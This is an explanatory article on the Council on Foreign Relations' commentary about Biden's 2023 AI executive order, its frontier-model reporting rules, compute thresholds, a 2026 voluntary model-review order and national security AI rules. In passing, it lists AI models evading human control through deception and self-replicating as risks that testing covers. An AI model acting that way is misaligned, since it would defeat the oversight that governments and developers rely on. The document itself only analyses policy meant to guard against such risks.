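# The Council on Foreign Relations' Digital and Cyberspace Policy Program on Biden's 2023 AI executive order

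## The program, the order and the first response

Executive Order 14110 was President Joe Biden's directive to the US federal government on artificial intelligence (AI). Biden signed it on 30 October 2023, and Donald Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, hours after taking office. The order was broader than any earlier federal action on AI. Its subjects included biological weapons, housing discrimination, visas for engineers, the labelling of AI-made images and the government's own use of AI.

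The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) was among the institutions that tracked the order. It is a nonpartisan membership organisation and think tank, founded in 1921, that publishes the magazine *Foreign Affairs*. Its Digital and Cyberspace Policy Program handles most of its work on technology. The program has published little about the order, only some short news items and a few signed articles on what came after it.

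### The program and its texts

The Council on Foreign Relations' *Digital and Cyberspace Policy Program* page lists AI alongside cyber threats to critical infrastructure, the fragmentation of the global digital ecosystem, and relations between governments and technology companies. The program's director, Adam Segal, has written mostly on Chinese technology and the geopolitics of the internet. According to his Council on Foreign Relations biography, he was a senior adviser at the State Department from April 2023 to June 2024, where he led work on the government's international digital policy. He was working for the Biden administration when the order came out and for about eight months afterwards, which may explain why he published nothing about it at the time.

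That left the subject mainly to Kat Duffy, the program's senior fellow. Duffy came to CFR from another think tank, the Atlantic Council, where she had run a task force on trust in the future web, according to her CFR profile. Her background is in human rights and corporate responsibility. When CFR hired her, *CFR Welcomes Kat Duffy as a Senior Fellow* listed contributing to the program's blog, Net Politics, among her duties. The blog carried a weekly news digest, *Cyber Week in Review*, which covered five stories in a paragraph each.

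The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) states that it "takes no institutional positions on matters of policy", so it has no institutional view of the order. A notice on its blog posts attributes the opinions in them to fellows and staff, so any judgment in Net Politics is that of the person who signed the post.

The digests report news, under staff bylines. Those that deal with the order, or with measures that grew out of it, include:

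- Duffy, *Cyber Week in Review*, 3 November 2023: the signing of the order.
- Duffy, 9 November 2023: a Senate bill that would have gone further than the order.
- Duffy, 26 January 2024: the launch of a federal AI research initiative.
- Duffy and Kyle Fendorf, 29 March 2024: rules for federal agencies' own use of AI. Fendorf was the program's research associate.
- Duffy and Fendorf, 25 October 2024: the National Security Memorandum on AI, which the order had called for.

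The index page of the Council on Foreign Relations' *Net Politics* blog also lists an item from 20 December 2024 on agencies' inventories of their AI uses.

The signed posts explain and argue at greater length. In its list of them the Council on Foreign Relations has three that bear on the order's fate:

- Michael C. Horowitz, 13 January 2025: *What to Know About the New U.S. AI Diffusion Policy and Export Controls*.
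- Horowitz, 24 January 2025: *What to Know About the New Trump Administration Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence*.
- Sebastian Elbaum and Maximilian Hippold, 5 August 2025: *AI in the Federal Government*.

All three date from the last week of Biden's term or later. There is no known signed post about the order itself from the months it was in force.

### What the order could and could not do

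An executive order is an instruction from the president to the executive branch. It can set priorities and deadlines for departments and use powers that Congress has already given the president, but it cannot make new law. Tim Fist, a fellow at the Center for a New American Security, a defence and security think tank, said in a collection of reactions that CNAS (2023) published on the day of the signing that such orders let the White House act quickly but create no regulatory authority beyond what the Constitution or Congress has granted. *Action on AI*, from Harvard's Belfer Center, likewise describes agencies acting "within existing resources and authorities".

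Biden needed a statute to place duties on private companies, and he relied on two. The Defense Production Act, a 1950 law, lets the president direct industry, and demand information from it, for national defence. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act gives the president control over certain foreign transactions during a declared emergency. Biden (2023) told Congress in a letter that he had authorised the commerce secretary to use the emergency powers for the parts of the order on foreign customers of American cloud computing services. He was concerned that these customers might rent computing power to train large models useful for cyberattacks.

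The order's reach within government was also limited. Its definition of "agency" excludes the independent regulatory agencies, including the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices. Biden could encourage those agencies to act on AI, but he did not command them to. He also could not bind the next president, who can withdraw an order without a vote in Congress. Trump had promised to withdraw this one well before the 2024 election, as Duffy and Fendorf noted that October.

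The White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) opens with eight principles. AI should be safe and secure. The country should promote innovation and competition, support workers, advance equity and civil rights, protect consumers, and protect privacy and civil liberties. The government should manage its own use of AI well, and the United States should lead abroad. After a section of definitions, the order sets out tasks for each principle in turn, most with a named official and a deadline.

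In Section 4 of the order, on safety and security, Biden gave the commerce secretary 270 days to produce guidelines through the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards laboratory. NIST had to write a companion for generative AI to its existing AI Risk Management Framework, start work on benchmarks for dangerous capabilities, and set out procedures for red-teaming, which is structured testing to find a system's flaws. The energy secretary also had 270 days to develop tools for checking whether models could produce nuclear, biological or chemical threats. These tasks placed no duties on companies, but the next subsection imposed reporting requirements on the developers of the largest models.

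Over the following year the agencies worked through the list. On 29 January 2024 the White House reported that nine agencies had submitted assessments of the risks of AI in critical infrastructure during the first ninety days. On 28 March the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees the agencies, issued its rules on their use of AI. These rules were final, although Duffy and Fendorf called them "draft guidance" in the next day's digest. The draft had come out the previous November, according to the privacy group EPIC's *OMB Finalizes Long-Awaited Guidance on Federal AI Use* (2024). The White House announced on 29 April that agencies had finished every 180-day task on time, according to the law firm Mintz (2024).

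The reporting requirements took longer to become a regulation. In September 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export control office, published a proposed rule. Its *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024) describes the rule as mandatory reporting for leading developers and cloud companies. Fendorf (2024) did not mention it in *Cyber Week in Review* four days later. The White House issued the National Security Memorandum, *Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, on 24 October 2024. The memorandum cites subsection 4.8 of the order as its origin. Trump revoked the order three months later.

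### The digest of 3 November 2023

Duffy's digest appeared four days after the signing and led with the order, covering it in one seven-sentence paragraph. She presented the order as a continuation of earlier work and named two precedents that Biden also cites in the order: the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a 2022 White House statement of principles, and the NIST framework, a voluntary guide to managing AI risk.

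Most of the paragraph lists measures, starting with safety tests that Duffy wrote the administration would force on developers of frontier models through the Defense Production Act. Departments would look for ways to reduce algorithmic discrimination in housing, federal benefits and criminal justice. There would be a system for reporting unsafe uses of AI in health care and drug development. For research, she listed the National AI Research Resource and new grants in fields such as climate change and health care. Her last two sentences covered ways to encourage AI. Agencies would use it to make software more secure, and small businesses and entrepreneurs would get technical help in developing it.

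The summary is fair, apart from one imprecise sentence. Duffy wrote that the administration would create the research resource to give researchers and students "data on AI development". In a newsletter shortly before the launch, CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, described a pilot programme for a shared research infrastructure that included computing power. The digest did not mention that the resource was a pilot or that it involved computing power.

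Duffy did not mention workers, privacy, the labelling of AI-generated content or skilled immigration. She also did not discuss the order's legal limits or how easily a later president could undo it. Much of this was due to lack of space, since the order runs to dozens of pages and she had a paragraph. But a reader who relied on the digest would have known roughly what the order contained and very little about how much of it was enforceable.

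She offered no verdict on the order. She came closest to distancing herself from it when she described its targets as "what policymakers see as" the short- and long-term risks of AI, which leaves open whether the policymakers were right.

The same digest covered the AI Safety Summit, which the British government held that week at Bletchley Park. Duffy wrote that critics thought the summit's focus on frontier models too narrow and complained that it had not adequately included independent researchers. She did not mention the order's critics, though they were just as easy to find that week. She also noted the awkwardness over China, which sent a vice minister while Britain's deputy prime minister said it was not appropriate for China to attend every session. She connected the order and the summit only by recording that both the United States and Britain planned to set up AI safety institutes.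 Vivek Chilukuri, who directed the technology program at CNAS, instead read the order as a "forceful and far-reaching attempt" to reassert American leadership in time for the summit.

### Judgments from the same day

CNAS published comments from eight of its staff within hours of the announcement, nearly all of them favourable. Paul Scharre, its executive vice president, called the order a significant step forward and predicted that its testing measures would ensure that the most powerful systems were safe before release. Fist was more cautious. He could not tell from the text released so far whether the government would be able to block an unsafe model, and he thought that anyone who wanted stronger regulation would probably have to wait for Congress. Others liked the order's goals but doubted the means. Bill Drexel welcomed the plan to hire AI specialists into government but said the competitive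 job market would make that hard. Michael Depp wanted to see other countries agree to something before he accepted the claims of American leadership.

The R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets and limited government, took the opposite side on the same day in *White House Executive Order Threatens to Put AI in a Regulatory Cage*. It argued that agencies would gradually turn vague instructions and voluntary guidance, above all the NIST framework, into what it called a "back-door regulatory regime". Government purchasing would add pressure, because companies that want federal contracts build what the contracts require. The institute also expected the FTC to treat the order as an invitation to pursue AI companies.

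The fear about the FTC was the weakest part of this, since the order's definition of an agency excludes the commission. If the FTC went after AI companies, it would be using powers it already had. The worry about voluntary guidance was stronger. A week later, in her digest of 9 November, Duffy wrote, without taking a side, that the order cites the NIST framework many times as a benchmark but leaves its use voluntary. Two senators, Mark Warner and Jerry Moran, had just proposed a bill to make it compulsory for federal agencies. R Street feared that agencies might erode the framework's voluntary status, while the senators saw that status as a gap that Congress should close.

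CNAS and R Street took similar views of the law. R Street conceded that it was unclear how far agencies could stretch their statutory authority, which is close to Fist's caution. Within those limits, Fist expected modest pressure on companies to behave more safely, while R Street expected a steady accumulation of permissions and paperwork. Sam Howell of CNAS and the R Street analysis both praised the plan to ease visas for skilled workers, a plan that Duffy's digest had left out.

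### Duffy's view in 2024

Duffy gave her opinion of the order on 13 February 2024, in an episode of CFR's podcast The President's Inbox titled *Governance of Artificial Intelligence, With Kat Duffy*. Her brief remarks are the only comment by her or Segal on the order's merits that has surfaced from those months. In CFR's transcript, she told the host, James M. Lindsay, that the order "tries to put some constraints" around AI development. She grouped it with export controls and the CHIPS Act, the 2022 semiconductor law, as partial measures in a country that was in "limbo". She said that China regulated its models closely and Europe was about to have an AI law, but the United States had not even passed a federal privacy law. This left the most transformative technology of the generation under corporate governance, which she said "is designed to manage investor risk", not risk to society. CFR's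 written summary the next month, *The President's Inbox Recap*, gave the order one sentence and described the government as mostly hands-off.

She complained that the United States had done too little, which puts her closer to Fist than to R Street. She also rejected the premise behind R Street's alarm, arguing that guardrails and innovation were a "false dichotomy" because limits on a creative process can direct investment and reduce waste. She gave no example from AI or any other industry to support this claim. Elsewhere in the interview, she acknowledged that European rules are widely seen as a barrier to innovation and said the tension between the two was healthy.

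Duffy was most concrete in the interview when discussing the Supreme Court's review of Chevron, a doctrine under which judges deferred to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. Duffy warned that if the Court ended that deference, every dispute over the meaning of a future AI act could go before a judge, with different courts giving different answers and companies unsure what the law was. The order faced the same risk because its agencies were relying on statutes written long before large language models existed. The Court overruled Chevron in June 2024, while many of those agencies were still working on the order's tasks.

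## Reporting requirements for frontier models

In section 4.2 of the order, Biden used the Defense Production Act to make AI developers report to the government. The commerce secretary had ninety days to start requiring information from any company that was developing a "dual-use foundation model" or showed an intent to develop one. The order defined these as models trained on broad data, generally by self-supervision (learning without human labels), that had at least tens of billions of parameters, or adjustable internal numbers, and worked in many contexts. They also had to be good, or easy to make good, at tasks that posed a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The order listed three examples: helping non-experts obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automating powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. A model met the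 definition even if it had safeguards to keep users from these abilities.

### What companies had to report

Companies had to describe their current and planned training, including how they protected it against sophisticated attackers. They had to report who owned and held the model's weights (the parameter values that training produces) and how they protected them, since anyone who steals the weights can run the model. They also had to report red-teaming results and what they had done about the problems it exposed. Until NIST finished its red-teaming guidance, they had to report the results of any tests they had run on four subjects: biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, the use of software to influence real or virtual events, and self-replication. Anyone who acquired, built or held a large enough computing cluster separately had to report its location and total computing power.

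Duffy wrote in her November 2023 digest that the order would "force developers of frontier models to conduct safety tests" and share them with the government. Section 4.2 does require sharing, but it does not require developers to run tests. Until NIST issued its guidance, the section covered red-teaming "that the company has conducted", so a company that had done none would have had no results to send. Section 4.4 supports this reading. In it, Biden asked the homeland security secretary to recommend ways of regulating models that might help with weapons of mass destruction, "including requirements for safety evaluations". He would probably not have needed that advice if section 4.2 had already made evaluations compulsory. The difference was probably small in practice, because the leading American labs had promised the White House in July 2023 to red-team their models, but it would have mattered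 for a developer that had made no such promise.

Duffy's wording blurs two of four arrangements that are easy to confuse:

| Arrangement | What the developer does | Can the government stop a release? | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting | Hands over information on training, security and test results | No | Section 4.2 of the order |
| Mandatory testing | Runs tests that the government prescribes | Only if failing has legal consequences | Not in section 4.2 |
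| Licensing | Gets permission before training or release | Yes | Not in section 4.2; disclaimed in Trump's order of June 2026 |
| Voluntary access | Lets officials examine a model before release, if it chooses | Not by itself | Trump's order of June 2026 |

Section 4.2 gave the government no power to block the release of an unsafe model, though Fist of CNAS was unsure about this on the day the order was signed. A company could have reported alarming test results and released the model the next day.

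### The compute thresholds

It is hard to know whether a model has dangerous abilities before someone has built it. Biden therefore told the commerce secretary to set technical conditions for reporting and update them regularly, and he set default thresholds to apply in the meantime. Developers had to report any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, meaning individual arithmetic steps. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23. A computing cluster had to be reported if its machines sat in one data centre, had network links of over 100 gigabits per second, and could in theory perform 10^20 operations per second in training.

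A common rule of thumb puts the number of operations needed to train a language model at 6 × parameters × training tokens, where a token is a word or part of one. For each token, the model uses every parameter in about one multiplication and one addition to make its prediction. Working out how to adjust the parameters then takes roughly four more operations per parameter, for a total of about six.

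Take a model with one trillion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens:

6 × 10^12 × (15 × 10^12) = 9 × 10^25 operations

That is just below the threshold. With 20 trillion tokens, the total is 1.2 × 10^26, and the developer has to report. The model reaches the threshold at about 16.7 trillion tokens, although a model trained on 16 trillion would be almost as capable as one trained on 17 trillion. The threshold for biological models is much lower, and a model with 20 billion parameters trained on one trillion tokens exceeds it, with a total of 1.2 × 10^23.

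A cluster at the reporting threshold of 10^20 operations per second would need a million seconds, or about 11.6 days, to reach the model threshold of 10^26 operations. Real training runs fall well short of a cluster's theoretical peak, and at 40 percent of it the same run would take 29 days. A company with such a cluster could therefore start and finish training a reportable model between two quarterly reports, which is a good reason to ask companies about planned training as well as finished models.

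Compute thresholds measure how much computation a developer uses rather than how dangerous the model is. Better methods let developers get the same abilities from less computation, so a fixed threshold misses more dangerous models each year. Biden's instruction to keep updating the conditions partly addressed this problem, though it depended on Commerce making the updates. When Commerce later proposed to write the thresholds into a regulation, *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule* (Omaar, 2024) objected to their use on behalf of the Center for Data Innovation, a technology policy think tank. The case for compute is that a developer can calculate it in advance and an official can check it without arguing about what counts as dangerous.

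### From a survey to two unfinished rules

Commerce met its first deadline. On 26 January 2024, two days before the 90-day limit, its Bureau of Industry and Security sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning dual-use foundation models. The bureau later called the survey a pilot.

The rule that the Bureau proposed that September would have made the survey a regular requirement. According to *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), as archived in AGORA, a collection of AI laws and policies, anyone covered would email the Bureau each quarter about training runs or clusters above the thresholds, including any planned for the next six months. The Bureau would reply with detailed questions, and the developer would have thirty days to answer. After filing a report, a developer with nothing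 new to declare would have to confirm that for seven consecutive quarters before it could stop reporting. The rule would have applied to individuals and universities as well as businesses.

The proposed rule raises the network speed threshold for clusters from the order's default of 100 gigabits per second to 300. It also drops the condition that the machines sit in one data centre, so a cluster spread over several sites could count. The rule has no separate threshold for biological models, so one trained with 10^24 operations would have been reportable under the order's defaults but not under the rule. This is a large omission, given how much of section 4 is about biological weapons.

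The public comment period on the proposed rule closed on 11 October 2024, less than four weeks before the presidential election. AGORA still listed the rule as a proposal in mid-November, and Trump revoked the executive order it was based on in January 2025. The program is not known to have commented on the proposal.

The requirement for cloud companies rested instead on the president's emergency powers and had a longer history. American providers would have to tell Commerce whenever a foreign customer used their machines to train a large model that could help with cyberattacks. The default test was narrower than the one for developers, because a model had to both exceed 10^26 operations and run on a cluster above the threshold. Providers would also have to make their foreign resellers verify their customers' identities and record their names, payment details and internet addresses.

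Trump had first ordered the identity checks on 19 January 2021, the last full day of his first term. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), the proposed rule of 29 January, cites that order first. The bureau had asked for comments in September 2021 and took more until 29 April 2024. No final version of either rule is known. The survey is the only demand that companies are known to have received under section 4.2.

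### Was the Defense Production Act stretched?

Critics objected that Biden was using the Defense Production Act for something Congress never intended. Congress passed it in the first months of the Korean War so that the president could secure supplies for the military. Its definition of national defence includes military and energy production, homeland security, stockpiling, space and directly related activity. A chatbot sold to the public is not obviously any of these. Biden was also asking AI companies for information about how dangerous their products were, rather than asking them to produce anything.

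Commerce defended the requirements in its proposed rule, *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (Federal Register, 2024). The Defense Production Act lets the president gather information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", including for studies of whether American industry can support national defence. Commerce argued that AI was already part of that industry. Manufacturers use it to make aircraft and tanks more manoeuvrable and to clean up satellite signals, and security firms use it to detect cyberattacks faster. Commerce said the government therefore needed to know which companies were building the largest models, in case it had to encourage the development of more. It also needed test results, because an unreliable model could kill people in military use, and security details, because an enemy could disable or manipulate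 a poorly protected model. Commerce added that foreign adversaries might use the models to develop weapons, and that the government had to know about dangerous abilities to prepare for them.

Most of this is persuasive. The Bureau has long surveyed defence industries, and questions about who makes a product and how well they protect it are ordinary. The last step is weaker, because if the government may demand test results from any company whose product an enemy could misuse, it is hard to say where the power ends. Even on Commerce's reading, the argument supports only collecting information and would not have justified requiring companies to run tests or wait for permission to release a model.

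No court is known to have ruled on the dispute. After the Supreme Court overturned Chevron, a judge would have had to interpret the act without deferring to Commerce.

### Trump's voluntary review

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed his own order on frontier models. Its immediate cause was Mythos, a model from the AI company Anthropic that could find and exploit hidden software flaws by itself. The Federal Register's *Executive Order 14409* (2026) gives officials sixty days to develop a classified test of models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the government's electronic intelligence service, decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to thirty days before they release it to other "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure. Trump stated that nothing in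 this section authorises mandatory licensing.

He also cited no statute as the basis for the scheme. Just Security, a law and policy journal, noted that he could not lawfully have made it compulsory without an existing statute or a new law from Congress.

Two CFR fellows, Matthew Ferren and Vinh Nguyen, reviewed the order that month in *Assessing Trump's Executive Order on AI Oversight*. They wrote separately, and both approved of the order as a beginning. Their work appears to be separate from the program's, since neither man's job title mentions the program. Ferren was an international affairs fellow in national security, and Nguyen was a senior fellow for AI.

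Nguyen considered the definition of a covered model to be the order's most consequential provision and the hardest to carry out. A model that looks unremarkable on its own can become a powerful hacking tool once someone connects it to other software and real networks, so he wanted officials to judge whole systems, including their data and how companies deploy them. Too narrow a definition would let dangerous systems escape review, while too broad a one would overwhelm the few people able to do the work. Biden had avoided this problem by counting operations. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, called the capability test a sturdier foundation for reviewing models than Biden's order. Capability is a better thing to measure, but the NSA's threshold is secret, whereas a developer could work out its position under Biden's thresholds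 with simple arithmetic.

Nguyen also argued that the government cannot assess the newest models because only the labs can see what they do. He thought early access could solve this if both sides treated it as real collaboration, which he considered more important than the legal text. Biden's order had tried to solve the same problem by requiring companies to report information, but this gave officials the companies' own test results and no access to the models.

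Ferren was more doubtful about what testing could achieve. He expected the American labs to take part, if only to put off stricter rules. But he thought it would be difficult to build a model that was useless for hacking and still worth buying, and he pointed out that other developers might soon match any ability the reviewers found. Researchers had already reproduced Mythos-style reasoning about software flaws with open-weight models, which anyone can download. Even a successful review would only give defenders more time, and he doubted they could use it well. He wrote that finding flaws is often the easy part, while school districts and water plants struggle to install the repairs. The government had also cut its own cybersecurity staff.

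### How the review has worked since June

Ferren was right that companies would take part. *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* (Hale, 2026) reports that by late June OpenAI, Google and others were submitting their latest models, and the White House was pressing Meta to join. It is less clear whether the companies took part freely. On 12 June, ten days after the order, Commerce imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which took both out of public use. Two weeks later OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. The administration cleared the model for general release on 8 July.

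The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, concluded from these events in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) that the scheme was voluntary in name only. It argued that the action against Anthropic was an implicit threat to every other developer, and that Biden's requirements had been small by comparison. The evidence on motive is mixed. OpenAI described its preview as part of its ongoing engagement with the government, and the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records that OpenAI and Anthropic had earlier agreed to give NIST access to major models before release. But Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the limited launch "bad news", and the company had planned to open the model to everyone that day. Officials had delayed a release, which section 4.2 never allowed them to do. The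 export controls are also hard to reconcile with the collaboration that Nguyen thought essential.

All of this happened before the framework for the reviews existed. The White House said on 3 August that it had finished the framework on time, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Officials went over it with invited companies the next day, and Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that nobody else would see it. Advisers told the companies that open-weight models would be left out for now, according to 高 (2026) in *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*, an article for the Chinese business news outlet Yicai. These are the models that Ferren expected to catch up.

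The secrecy extends to the results. In June, Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* cited a Wall Street Journal report that officials had told Commerce's own testing centre, the former AI Safety Institute, to stop publishing its model reviews while the order took effect. In September, Hale's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* (2026) reported a lawsuit against federal agencies over the hidden framework. It was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner wrote in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) that outsiders did not know, among other things, which models it covered.

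Without published results, outsiders cannot tell whether the reviews have caught or missed a dangerous ability. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, and that no outside expert is in a position to catch a mistake. It proposes that federally funded research centres, which take no money from the developers, check the assessments, and that NIST publish criteria for choosing trusted partners. The centres already have secure facilities and staff with security clearances, so this could also ease the shortage of qualified people that worried Nguyen, though the review would be slower.

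## National security: the 2024 memorandum and the chip export rule

Biden's order left most military and intelligence uses of AI to a separate memorandum. In section 4.8, he told his national security staff to draft it, covering how military and intelligence agencies should adopt AI and how adversaries might use it, according to *White House Issues National Security Memorandum on Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2024), a summary by the law firm Covington.

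OMB's March 2024 rules did not apply to "national security systems", a category from federal information security law. The category covers systems used for intelligence, codes, military command or weapons, as well as those that hold classified information. It excludes routine business systems such as payroll, even at the Pentagon, so OMB's rules covered the Pentagon's payroll system but not its targeting software. The same law keeps national security systems largely outside OMB's authority, which probably explains why Biden wanted separate rules for them. Duffy and Fendorf described OMB's rules as covering "unclassified systems", which is roughly right, but software built into a weapon is a national security system even if it is unclassified.

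### What Biden ordered in October 2024

The White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) sets three aims for the United States: to lead the development of safe AI, to use powerful AI in its security agencies with suitable safeguards, and to help build international rules.

Under the first aim, Biden declared it a national security priority to help noncitizens with AI skills enter and work in the country. He could not create new visas, so he told the State, Defense and Homeland Security departments to use their existing powers. His national security adviser had 90 days to convene agencies to speed up visa processing for people working with sensitive technologies. On chips, the intelligence director's office had 180 days to identify the critical points in the AI supply chain and the most plausible ways foreign actors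 could disrupt them. The committee that screens foreign investments was to consider whether a deal would expose training techniques or other secrets.

Biden also wanted the government to test models itself. The NSA had 120 days to develop classified tests of whether a model could help with cyberattacks, and the Energy Department had 120 days to do the same for nuclear and radiological risks. The AI Safety Institute led voluntary unclassified testing. For the third aim, the State Department had 120 days to write a strategy for promoting international norms.

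Biden signed the memorandum 88 days before he left office, so Trump's officials inherited every deadline of 90 days or more, including those for the visa talks, the supply chain list and the international strategy.

### Prohibited and high-impact uses

The rules on agencies' own use of AI are in a companion document, the White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024). It bans nine uses. For example, agencies may not use AI to track people solely because they exercise constitutional rights such as free speech, or to infer a person's religion, ethnicity or sexual orientation from biometric data alone. They also may not remove the human "in the loop" from actions critical to a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons.

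The bans are worded narrowly. Two of the nine, on free speech and on discrimination, forbid only conduct that is already unlawful. Others are limited by the word "solely", so an agency that guessed someone's religion from face scans combined with purchase records would not break the biometric ban. Every ban also depends on the agency's "intent or purpose", so none covers unintended harm.

A larger class of "high-impact" uses ranks below the bans. In these uses, an AI system's output is a principal basis for a decision that could create serious risks to security, rights or safety. Examples include using biometrics to identify people in real time for military or police action, labelling someone a suspected terrorist, and running malicious software that rewrites itself without human oversight. Some activities can be either banned or high-impact, depending on how much of the decision is left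 to AI. For example, an agency may not let AI make the final ruling on an asylum claim, but it may let AI influence the ruling if the agency follows the safeguards.

Before using a high-impact system, an agency must:

- write a risk assessment that weighs the expected benefits against the risks and considers alternatives to AI
- check the quality of the data
- test the system in realistic conditions
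- get an evaluation from people who did not build it, where practicable
- train the operators, including in the danger of trusting the machine too much
- make particular people accountable for decisions and keep monitoring the system in use.

Agencies had 180 days to begin all this, which put the deadline in late April 2025, three months into Trump's term.

An agency's chief AI officer can waive any of these safeguards for a particular system for up to a year, and can renew the waiver, but cannot waive the nine bans. The officer must first find in writing that the safeguard would increase risks to privacy, civil liberties or safety, gravely damage national security, or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The last ground is broad. The officer must report each waiver to the department head and the White House within three days, and the larger departments must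 publish a yearly count.

A bigger weakness is that the chief AI officer, who grants exceptions, is also responsible for removing barriers to AI within the agency and normally chairs the board that oversees its use. The officer may therefore be the person who most wants the system running.

### Duffy and Fendorf's argument

The digest of 25 October 2024, published the day after the memorandum, comes closer to a verdict than the program's other short news items. Duffy and Fendorf called the memorandum and framework a "critical tool" for balancing innovation with rights and democratic values, because most national security uses of AI are classified and some carry extremely high risks. Their sentence is missing a few words and doesn't say what classification "limits", but they presumably meant outside scrutiny.

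The point about secrecy is sound, and Biden's memorandum also lists the public's lack of information among the risks of AI in national security. But secrecy also makes the safeguards harder to trust. On the day of the release, the American Civil Liberties Union objected that national security agencies should not be left to police themselves. The framework supports this objection. Agencies send their inventories of high-impact uses to the White House but do not have to publish them. Privacy officers write yearly reports, which become public only as far as classification allows. Nobody outside the government can enforce the framework because, according to a footnote, it creates no legal rights. A yearly waiver count would show how many exceptions an agency had made, but not whether they concerned translation software or terrorist watch lists.

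The second reason is hard to dispute. In its report on the launch, Stars and Stripes (2024) named mass surveillance, cyberattacks and lethal autonomous devices among the dangers of government AI. The framework added almost nothing on autonomous weapons, one of the gravest of these risks, because it left them to an existing Pentagon policy, Directive 3000.09. That directive requires that people be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. It also requires senior officials to review many autonomous weapons, but it does not ban them.

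Two other statements in the digest go further than the public documents support. Duffy and Fendorf called the memorandum the government's first guidance on managing AI risks in national security systems. It was the first set of rules for all the security agencies, but the framework cites earlier guidance from the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies. They also wrote that it "elevates the importance" of collecting intelligence on adversaries' AI capabilities. The public text orders a review of intelligence priorities, but the review concerns foreign threats to American AI companies and chip makers. Biden addressed how to counter adversaries' own AI in a classified annex, so the digest may still be right about the policy.

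A weaker version of their conclusion holds. The framework gave officials a common list of prohibitions and a procedure for everything else, which the security agencies had not had before. Whether it balanced innovation and rights depended on how the agencies used their discretion, which nobody could know one day after publication.

### Horowitz's different emphasis

Three months later, in a post for the Council on Foreign Relations dated 24 January 2025, Horowitz wrote that the memorandum reflected Biden's commitment to "accelerating the adoption of trustworthy AI" by national security agencies. He did not mention the bans or the waivers.

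His background may explain some of this. He had been deputy assistant secretary of defense for force development and emerging capabilities and directed the Pentagon's Emerging Capabilities Policy Office, according to the note on him in Nguyen and Horowitz's *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right*, a June 2026 CFR article. An official in those posts would have seen slow procurement as a danger in itself. Duffy, who came from human rights work, considered the limits first.

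The memorandum supports both readings. Biden warned that the country risked losing ground to competitors if it did not move with "responsible speed", and he ordered work on faster buying and on sharing AI systems between agencies. He also made the safeguards a condition of using high-impact systems. Horowitz's one specific example is doubtful. He wrote that the memorandum required national security agencies to run pilot projects with frontier AI. The only such pilot in the public text belongs to the Energy Department, which had to test whether AI and data held in separate places could support training at frontier-model scale. The department's other new pilot was to provide facilities for classified tests of chemical and biological risks. Horowitz may have had the classified annex in mind, but nothing in the public text requires the Pentagon or the CIA to run a pilot with frontier AI.

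### The chip export rule of January 2025

On 13 January 2025, a week before Trump took office, the Commerce Department issued worldwide controls on the export of advanced AI chips and models. The rule rested on export control law, so it did not depend on Biden's order. The Carnegie Endowment's *With Its Latest Rule, the U.S. Tries to Govern AI’s Global Spread* (2025) called it one of the Biden administration's most ambitious economic and technological policies.

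Horowitz explained it the same day in the Council on Foreign Relations' *What to Know About the New U.S. AI Diffusion Policy* (2025). The rule sorted the world into three groups. Eighteen close allies, such as Britain, Japan and Taiwan, were mostly exempt. Countries under an American arms embargo, including China and Russia, could expect to get nothing. Everyone else, including Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, could buy chips up to a limit:

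| Buyer or destination in the middle group | Limit |
|---|---|
| Small orders | About 1,700 of Nvidia's H100 chips, outside the country caps |
| Country with no approved company | 50,000 chips |
| Company approved to build in one country | 320,000 chips over two years |
| American company approved to build worldwide | No fixed number, but shares by location |

The location limits were meant to keep the largest data centres in the United States or allied countries. An approved American company had to keep at least half of its AI computing power in the United States, and at least three quarters in the United States and allied countries combined. It could place no more than 7 percent in any one other country. A company with a million identical chips could therefore place up to 250,000 outside the United States and its allies, but would have needed at least four countries to place them all, because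 each could receive no more than 70,000.

Cloud computing needed its own provisions because Chinese companies such as ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, could legally rent American chips in Southeast Asia or the Middle East. One measure, according to Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025), applied when a cloud provider helped a customer from outside the allied group train a powerful model. The provider had to treat this as a "red flag" and ask whether the customer meant to take the model abroad.

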